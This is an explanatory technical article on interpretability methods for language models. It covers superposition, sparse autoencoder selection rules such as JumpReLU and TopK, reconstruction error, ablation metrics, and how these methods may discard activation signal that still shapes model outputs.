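# How interpretability methods discard activations, and whether the discarded signal still drives behavior

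## Activations, features and what an explanation leaves out

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each word on the way from input to output. There are too many of these numbers to understand directly, so researchers simplify them. They rewrite the activations as a short list of recognizable parts, describe each part from its clearest examples, and keep only the connections that seem to matter for a particular answer. Each step leaves out some of the network's activity, which may or may not affect the output.

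### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

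*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms of a residual stream, a vector for each token that is updated at every layer. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token itself, and each layer adds its output. Information passes between layers only through this sum, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. A small component from an early layer can therefore go unused by many layers and still reach a later layer that depends on it.

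Space in the stream is limited, since a single block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so does the second half. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match gives the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than coordinates.

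### Features and interference

A feature is a learned direction in activation space that is meant to represent one concept, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than *m* features if their directions overlap.

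In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained each network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. When most features were active most of the time, the network stored as many as it had dimensions and dropped the others, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more features than dimensions by using directions that were not quite perpendicular. This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

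The arithmetic is short. Let feature *i* have strength fᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length one. Reading feature *i* from an activation x, by taking the dot product with its direction, gives

wᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first is active, with strength *t*, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one, *t*. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

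When there are more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap. For *d* directions in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.03, so a feature of strength 10 produces a false reading of about 0.3 on a typical other feature. Many weak readings could be interference of this kind. A network can filter some of it out, since a ReLU with a negative offset removes small positive readings as well as negative ones. In the toy models, the experimenters knew the true features because they chose them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so it is hard to tell which weak readings are interference.

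### Sparse autoencoders and their error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to estimate such a list. It takes an activation x and computes an encoder score for each of its features, usually many more features than x has dimensions. A selection rule keeps a few scores and sets the others to zero, which leaves a vector z of coefficients. The SAE then rebuilds the activation:

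x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the feature directions and b is a constant offset. Training pushes x̂ toward x while holding down the number or size of the nonzero coefficients. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which about 60 are active on an average token.

The rebuilt activation is never perfect. The reconstruction error is the vector

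e = x − x̂

so that x = Dz + b + e holds exactly, with the readable part in Dz and everything the SAE missed in e. The standard summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU): the average squared length of e, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time. Because the average gives each direction weight in proportion to its variance, a few very large directions can hide poor reconstruction of the others, a problem that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents.

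FVU measures the size of an explanation's error but not its effect on the output. For example, let x = (3, 0.2) and let the output be 20·x₂ − x₁, which is 4 − 3 = +1. An explanation that keeps only the first coordinate loses 0.04 out of 9.04 in squared length, or 0.4%, but changes the output from +1 to −3. Keeping only the second coordinate loses 99.6% of the squared length, but the output is +4, still positive. Each coordinate contributes its value multiplied by its weight in the output, so the second contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4 and the first contributes −1 × 3 = −3. If the second coordinate's weight were 0 instead of 20, dropping that coordinate would not change the output, so x alone is not enough to determine which coordinates matter.

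### Ablation, patching and KL divergence

To find out which case holds, researchers change part of a network's activity and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they replace that activity with zero, an average or the value from another input. Ablation is a form of patching, which means running a model with an activation replaced by a chosen one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Because the two prompts share their grammar and topic, the patch tests only what the model stores about the landmark, whereas zeroing the same activation would disturb everything it held.

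The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model far outside its normal range of activity. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another input, removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose that x₂ in the example above is close to 0.2 on every input. Zero ablation moves the output from +1 to −3, while replacing x₂ with its average leaves the output at +1. Both results are correct, because the output depends on x₂ being present even though x₂ does not help distinguish one input from another.

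Removing a component on its own may also change nothing even when the model normally uses it, because other components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active only when another one fails, and cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

The change in output also needs a measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities p of the untouched model with the probabilities q of the altered one:

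KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree on every token. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Many papers instead report the change in loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) for the token that actually came next. If some predictions improve while others worsen, the loss can stay the same, but the KL divergence will still be above zero.

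### Three places where signal drops out

Signal is first lost when an SAE encodes an activation. The selection rule drops features that score too low, and some structure in the activation matches no feature the SAE has learned. Both kinds of loss end up in e, except where the selected features compensate for them.

More information is lost when someone describes a feature. The usual method is to collect the passages on which the feature's coefficient is largest and write a label that fits them. Weaker coefficients stay in the reconstruction, but the label may not apply to them. One reason to concentrate on the strong cases is that they are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found this for neurons, which were easier to interpret the higher their activation. However, the activations that are easiest to interpret are not necessarily the ones the model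 uses.

Pruning a circuit removes still more. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behavior. They usually choose it by estimating how much each part contributes to the output and deleting the parts that contribute least. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of parts in a diagram about tenfold and, by their own measure, explain 20% less of the behavior. This loss adds to the earlier ones, because a pruned circuit contains only features that survived encoding, and their labels are based on the examples that activate them most strongly.

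### Interference or working signal

Weak activity that an explanation drops may be interference that doesn't affect the output, or it may help produce the output. There is evidence for both, from different models and different kinds of signal.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that some of the connections researchers compute between features are essentially noise. These spurious connections arise because the features overlap, and they make the model's loss worse or at least do not improve it. Olah and colleagues are less sure that researchers can ignore them when checking whether a model is safe, and say that this claim needs serious scrutiny. They also show that deleting small connections would not remove only the spurious ones, because genuine and spurious connections in a language model overlap in size.

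In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each connection by its estimated effect on the output, in KL divergence, and for samples of the connections they also measured whether removal raised or lowered the loss. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only do harm. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which connections to delete by size gave far worse results at the same sparsity, because helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. These results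 are for weights in a very small model and may not hold for activations or larger models.

Several results on activations in larger models suggest the opposite. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after the third block of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the residual stream's variance. Yet projecting activations onto the high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. The paper's explanation is that a direction's importance equals its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, much as in the two-coordinate example. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the paper also finds that average sensitivity is about equal in all directions, and the formula would then make the high-variance directions the most important. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) similarly finds, in six models, that predicting the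 next token takes 70–90% of the stream's width and that variance doesn't indicate which directions are needed.

Part of the reason may lie at the end of the network. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. The directions this matrix amplifies least barely change the logits overall, but they account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates, which determines which token ranks first.

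The most direct test compares the effects of swapping a small component and a large one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a direction for each vocabulary token from the average effect of an activation on the chance that the model produces that token, now or later. They then split vectors representing particular concepts into the part that a few of these directions could express and the remainder. With 16 directions, the expressible part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Shi and colleagues, who review the experiment, note that the models are proprietary and that they found no replication. Because Gurnee and colleagues derived the directions from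 effects on the output, the test was also bound to favor the small part somewhat, but that part still affected the output far more than the remainder did in this task. The experiment does not show whether an SAE trained on the same activations would keep the small part or leave it in e.

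## Gates, thresholds and top-k rules in sparse autoencoders

For each token, an SAE computes thousands of encoder scores and sets nearly all of them to zero. The score of feature *i* is

sᵢ = wᵢ·x + cᵢ

where wᵢ is a learned direction for reading the activation x, and cᵢ is a learned offset. Researchers applied five main selection rules to language models in 2023 and 2024, each meant to repair a fault in an earlier one.

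A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose an SAE has four features whose directions are orthonormal (length one and at right angles to each other). Their scores on one token are 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and these are the activation's exact coordinates, so keeping all four unchanged would rebuild it perfectly. The activation's squared length is 4 + 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 5.26. Because the directions are orthonormal, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the amounts the rule subtracts from the coordinates.

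### ReLU with an L1 penalty

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with the simplest rule, a ReLU:

zᵢ = max(sᵢ, 0)

A ReLU discards only negative scores, so the sparsity has to come from training. The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, weighted by λ. The number of nonzero coefficients, called L0, measures sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has a slope everywhere except at zero. It also requires the feature directions to have a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction.

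The trouble is that L1 penalizes the size of a coefficient as well as its presence. If a feature's true strength is *g*, the best coefficient minimizes (g − z)² + λz, which gives

z = g − λ/2

or zero if *g* is below λ/2. Every surviving coefficient is therefore too small by the same amount, an effect called shrinkage, and weak features disappear. With λ = 0.8, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from each score in the example and leaves 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The squared error is 3 × 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.57, or 10.8% of the squared length. Only 0.09 of that comes from the feature that vanished. The remaining 0.48 comes from shrinking the three that survived.

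Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured feature suppression in Pythia-70M, a small, open six-layer model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the true activations. They then froze the encoder, which kept the same features active on the same tokens, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature without the penalty. This cut the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction loss) caused by the reconstructions. Some of the damage therefore came from wrong coefficients on correctly chosen features, but rescaling cannot restore a feature that the encoder has set to zero.

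As the formula predicts, weak features needed the largest relative corrections. Frequently active features did too, which the formula does not predict because it does not include frequency.

### Gated SAEs and JumpReLU

A ReLU encoder uses one number both to detect a feature and to measure its strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two jobs. Their Gated SAE computes a gate score gᵢ and a magnitude score mᵢ for each feature:

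zᵢ = max(mᵢ, 0) if gᵢ > 0, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate scores, so it no longer pulls the magnitudes down. The on/off step passes no gradient back to the gates, so an extra loss term trains them to reconstruct the activation from their positive scores alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder. This second reconstruction adds 50% to the computation in each training step.

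On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs for a similar reconstruction. Their reconstructions had close to the right length, while those of the ReLU SAEs were too short and got shorter as the sparsity penalty grew. Human raters who did not know which kind of SAE each feature came from found features from both kinds about equally interpretable.

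To save parameters, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues made each feature's gate and magnitude scores share a reading direction, and this made the gate equivalent to a single cutoff on the magnitude score. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such a cutoff θᵢ directly for each feature. The resulting rule is JumpReLU:

zᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ > θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

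In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the activations 2.0, 0.9 and 0.6 at full strength and drops 0.3. The dropped activation accounts for 0.09 of the total squared activation of 5.26, or 1.7%. A Gated SAE whose gates open at the same cutoff gives the same result.

The main reason for a cutoff above zero is interference, which can give an absent feature a slightly positive score. With a ReLU, the only way to remove these false scores is to lower the offset cᵢ, which lowers genuine scores by the same amount. A separate cutoff removes the false scores without changing the large ones. However, it depends only on the size of the score, so it also removes genuine features that are weakly present, and a small change in the activation can move a score near the cutoff from one side to the other.

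JumpReLU SAEs train with an L0 penalty, λ times the number of nonzero coefficients. In an orthonormal dictionary, dropping a score *s* adds s² to the squared error and lowers the penalty by λ, so the best cutoff is √λ, and the cutoff of 0.5 in the example corresponds to λ = 0.25. The best cutoff is harder to work out when directions overlap. The loss on a single token also gives no useful slope for adjusting the cutoff, because moving it slightly changes nothing unless a score lies exactly there. The average loss over many tokens does have a slope, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate from the scores in a narrow window around the cutoff. Training raises the cutoff if keeping a borderline score reduces the squared error by less than λ on average, and lowers it if the reduction is greater.

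This calculation does not use the language model's output. Neither do the other rules in their standard form, because the autoencoders that use them are trained on reconstruction. Any of these rules can therefore drop a small component that strongly affects the output.

JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, more accurately than Gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs when all three had the same number of active features.

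### TopK and BatchTopK

The L1 and L0 penalties control the number of active features only indirectly. Researchers have to try several values of λ to get the sparsity they want. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead fixed the number in advance, with a rule from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey:

zᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the K largest scores, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

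The main training loss is then just the squared error. With K = 2, the example keeps 2.0 and 0.9 and drops 0.6 and 0.3, which loses 0.45 of the total squared activation of 5.26, or 8.6%. This is more than JumpReLU loses only because K = 2 keeps one fewer feature. With K = 3, both rules lose 1.7%.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. To test for shrinkage, they held the selected features fixed and searched for the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. This raised the coefficients of ReLU SAEs on average, but not those of TopK SAEs. Even with the best coefficients, the ReLU SAEs remained less accurate than the TopK SAEs, so the L1 penalty must also have led to worse features or worse selections.

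They also list the removal of small activations as an advantage, because it makes randomly chosen examples of a feature more consistent. As evidence, they automatically described features with short token patterns. The patterns for TopK SAEs caught more than 1.5 times the share of a feature's activations that the patterns for ReLU SAEs did, with only slightly more false alarms. This fits the idea that many weak ReLU activations are spurious. However, the test measures how easily simple patterns can describe the remaining activations, and weak activations that follow no simple pattern could still affect the model's output.

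The scores that TopK discards are also unreliable measures of what the reconstruction is missing. When Gao and colleagues raised K after training, the reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Training had used only the K largest scores, so the lower ones had not become useful coefficients. Training with two values of K at once largely solved this, but slightly reduced accuracy at the original K. Some features also stop being selected at all. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features in some SAEs were "dead" in this way. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by training dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

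TopK gives every token the same number of features, which Gao and colleagues name as a probable weakness. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead pool the scores from a batch of *n* tokens and keep the *n* × K largest. Suppose a second token in the example has scores 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With K = 2, the batch keeps the four largest scores, 2.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. Together the two tokens lose 0.14 of a total squared length of 5.80, or 2.4%. They would lose 7.9% if each got two features.

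BatchTopK lowers the total loss by reducing the first token's loss from 8.6% to 1.7%, but it raises the second's from 1.9% to 9.3%. Because it minimizes total loss, tokens with short activations lose features to tokens with long ones.

During training, a token's active features depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest score kept in each of many batches (0.6 in the example) and use the average as a fixed cutoff. A trained BatchTopK SAE thus works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same cutoff for every feature. The number of active features varied from one to more than 80 per token, and the lowest counts came mostly from the marker at the start of a text, where the activation contains little information.

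BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest level, with 16 features per token. At the other levels, JumpReLU preserved the predictions better despite its larger error, although the two SAEs' numbers of active features matched only approximately.

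### Rules in use in 2025 and 2026

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK are all in current use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release uses Matryoshka training, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. Matryoshka training changes which features an SAE learns but can be combined with any of the selection rules. The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

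*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses BatchTopK for all the SAEs in its main comparison, with an average of 20 features per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes switching to a fixed cutoff after training. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also trains TopK SAEs.

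Top-k rules differ in how they treat negative scores. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* ranks scores by absolute value, so a strongly negative score can be selected unless a ReLU removes it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, applies the ReLU before ranking.

None of these rules gives a reason to choose one number of features over another. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of TopK in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. They propose choosing the number separately for each activation, so that the norm of the coefficient vector matches the norm of the activation. Without tuning K, their SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs.

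### Signals spread over many directions

All five rules preserve more of a signal when it is concentrated in a few features. If a signal of length 2, as long as the strongest one in the example, is spread evenly over 100 directions, each coordinate is 0.2. JumpReLU with a cutoff of 0.5 then removes the whole signal, and TopK with K = 2 keeps 2% of its squared length.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, apply this idea to text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains recurring words, such as "wait", while the reasoning itself can take many forms. They model the activation as

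x = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the recurring cue, and *a* is its fixed strength. The vector *g* represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It has an independent Gaussian coordinate of variance 1/(*k* − 1) along each of *k* − 1 further directions, so the expected squared length of b·g is b². All *k* directions are orthonormal, and the dictionary consists of these directions alone. An SAE with no sparsity pressure would therefore reconstruct x perfectly, so any loss must come from the selection rule.

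With an L1 penalty, the cue's coefficient is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For the spread-out part, let u = λ√(*k* − 1)/(2b), which is the amount subtracted, λ/2, divided by the standard deviation of one coordinate. The expected squared length of its coefficients is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

Let *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.4 and *k* − 1 = 100. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty removes any with magnitude below 0.2. The bound on the spread-out part's remaining squared length is 5.4% of the original, and the exact formula in the proof gives 1.2%. If the same signal spreads over 400 directions, the bound falls below 0.01%.

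For TopK, which keeps K features, the expected share of the spread-out part that survives is at most

K/(*k* − 1) · (2 ln(2(*k* − 1)) + 2)

This is of order K log *k* / *k*, so it goes to zero as *k* grows with K fixed. TopK keeps the cue whenever its size exceeds the K-th largest of the other coordinates, and drops it with probability at most 2(*k* − 1)·e^(−a²(*k* − 1)/(2b²)). With K = 20, 1,000 spread-out directions, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, the cue has 4% of the squared length of the spread-out part, yet TopK drops it in fewer than 1 in 200,000 cases and keeps at most 34% of the spread-out part.

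The TopK bound is loose because the proof treats all K selected coordinates as equal in size to the largest. The actual expected share of squared length held by the 20 largest of 1,000 Gaussian coordinates is about 14%. For K = 20, the bound exceeds 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until there are almost 300 directions. If the signal spreads over 100 directions, the 20 largest coordinates hold about 65% of its squared length. TopK therefore discards most of a signal only when the signal spreads over many more than K directions.

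### The reasoning-feature experiments

Ma and colleagues then tested features that researchers might take to represent reasoning. They compared 1,000 passages of worked reasoning with 1,000 of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's largest coefficient in each passage and selected the 100 features with the greatest standardized difference between the two sets. The main runs used two Gemma 3 models, a Llama model trained to reason, and two collections of reasoning text, in 14 combinations of model, layer and collection.

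Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text, such as three words at the start or a short phrase in the middle. Between 45% and 90% of the selected features responded, depending on the combination. Eight further runs, with other models or other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43–96%. These figures include weak responses, and the researchers classified each feature by whichever insertion method worked best. In the main runs, 23–66% of features responded strongly, by at least 0.8 standard deviations, compared with only 1–2% in Gemma 2 2B. Many features therefore depended on particular words, but the strength of that dependence varied greatly between models.

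The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for features that did not respond to inserted words. The model generated a hypothesis about what pattern each feature detected and wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages on which the feature was strongest. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature's coefficient exceeded half of its maximum on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the coefficient fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way in the main runs met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked solution.

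The strict criteria required a feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on text that merely sounded like reasoning, and stable when the wording changed. A feature that combined a verbal cue with some real information about the reasoning would fail, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The selection method may also have favored features that respond to cues, because a feature's largest coefficient in a passage can come from a single word.

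In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues added the directions of the three top features to the activations of Gemma 3 12B, at twice each feature's maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the features and did not change for the third. Some of these drops are large, although the paper summarizes the effects as minimal changes or degradations. The directions clearly affected the output at that strength, but disrupting the model this way does not show that it normally uses them to reason.

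These experiments examine the features that remained after selection. They do not recover the signal the SAEs discarded or test whether the model used it. The results fit the theory, but they would look similar if reasoning were represented by many features together, or in a way that no set of directions captures.

### How closely real activations fit the analysis

The theory covers L1 and TopK, but the Gemma 3 SAEs in the experiments use JumpReLU, which can discard less than L1. In the L1 example above, the penalty left 1.2% of the spread-out part. A JumpReLU cutoff at the same point, 0.2, would leave about 26%, because JumpReLU does not shrink the coordinates that pass the cutoff.

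Real dictionaries are also far from orthonormal, because they hold more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A set of that many directions can exist with no overlap above a certain limit, but Lee and colleagues found that the largest overlap in trained dictionaries often exceeded it. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical.

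Overlap can hide features even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three features in a plane. The first points along one axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the opposing features largely cancel. The SAE then assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the missing feature. But the activation contains only the difference between the two opposing features, so a later layer cannot separate them either. In the paper's analysis, which omits offsets and the L1 penalty, an SAE is guaranteed to recover every feature only when the features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

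A larger dictionary can also help if certain combinations of directions recur, because an SAE can learn one feature for each combination and represent it with a single coefficient. The model of Ma and colleagues excludes this because its dictionary is fixed and the spread-out part has no recurring combinations. Actual reasoning presumably has some, so an SAE could keep more of it than the theory suggests.

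The assumption that the signal is evenly spread is also doubtful. In GPT-2, for instance, a few dimensions hold most of the variance, and selection rules capture an uneven signal more easily. But the results of *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* suggest that the signal that matters to the output may be spread more widely than the variance. If so, a rule that minimizes squared error could keep most of the variance and still lose many small components that the model uses.

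The standard rules also treat each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK shares one level of sparsity pressure across a batch but still assumes that the features of different tokens are independent. Luo and colleagues found that they are not independent in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, where activations stayed partly aligned with a feature's direction after the token on which the feature was active. Adding weighted copies of earlier tokens' coefficients to the reconstruction reduced the error on new text, but adding coefficients from shuffled documents did not. Part of what the SAEs had discarded was therefore information carried over from earlier in the text, along directions the SAEs had already learned.

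## The size and structure of the reconstruction error

Papers mostly report the size of the reconstruction error e using two measures, both of which can make a large error look small. One is FVU, and the other is loss recovered, which compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE's reconstruction.

### Loss recovered

To compute loss recovered, researchers run the model on the same text three times: unchanged, with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x, and with zeros in place of x. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the usual definition, which amounts to

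loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where each L is the average prediction loss in that run. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the activation zeroed is 13. The score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the SAE raises the loss by 1 nat. The geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token falls from e⁻² (13.5%) to e⁻³ (5.0%).

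The score is high because the baseline is a model that no longer works. Zeroing the residual stream at one layer removes everything the earlier layers computed. The resulting loss of 13 is worse than guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 11.5 nats. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would score 67%. Readers also cannot convert a score back into nats without knowing the losses of the original and ablated models.

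Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. They considered the zero baseline too easy, so they also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and got 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures can differ so much for the same SAE because lowering the loss by the last fraction of a nat takes a lot of training compute.

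*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, as its main check on the model's output. *SAEBench* treats a good balance between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, since small gains in that balance may not make an SAE more useful.

FVU and the added loss tend to move together within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active features (K) fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error followed a clean power law with both the added loss and the KL divergence. The relationship no longer held when they changed K after training. FVU can therefore reasonably indicate which of two similar SAEs does less damage, but it is a poor guide across different models, as the next case shows.

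### Massive activations and explained variance

Some language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from many other positions. Because these values are so large, the activations vary far more along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), than along any other. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

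The effect on FVU follows from splitting the error in two. Let w₁ be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The part of e along PC1 and the part at right angles to it have squared lengths that add up to the squared length of e. Dividing each by the variance available in its own part gives

FVU = w₁ · FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

FVU₁ is the unexplained fraction along PC1, and FVU_rest is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

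FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w₁ is 0.99888, so the correction factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, for an FVU of 0.037%. Multiplying this FVU by 890 gives 33%, which matches the 33.0% Delisle and Tan measured directly. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in every model they checked.

The table gives results for four of the models, all from TopK SAEs with 64 active features. Added loss is the increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The bypass is a correction that Delisle and Tan propose.

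| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1, with bypass | Added loss in nats, standard | Added loss in nats, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |

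The Qwen SAEs' fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/180 of the Gemma SAEs'. But outside the first principal component (PC1), the Qwen SAEs' error is about 1.5 times as large as the Gemma SAEs', and they damage the model's predictions more.

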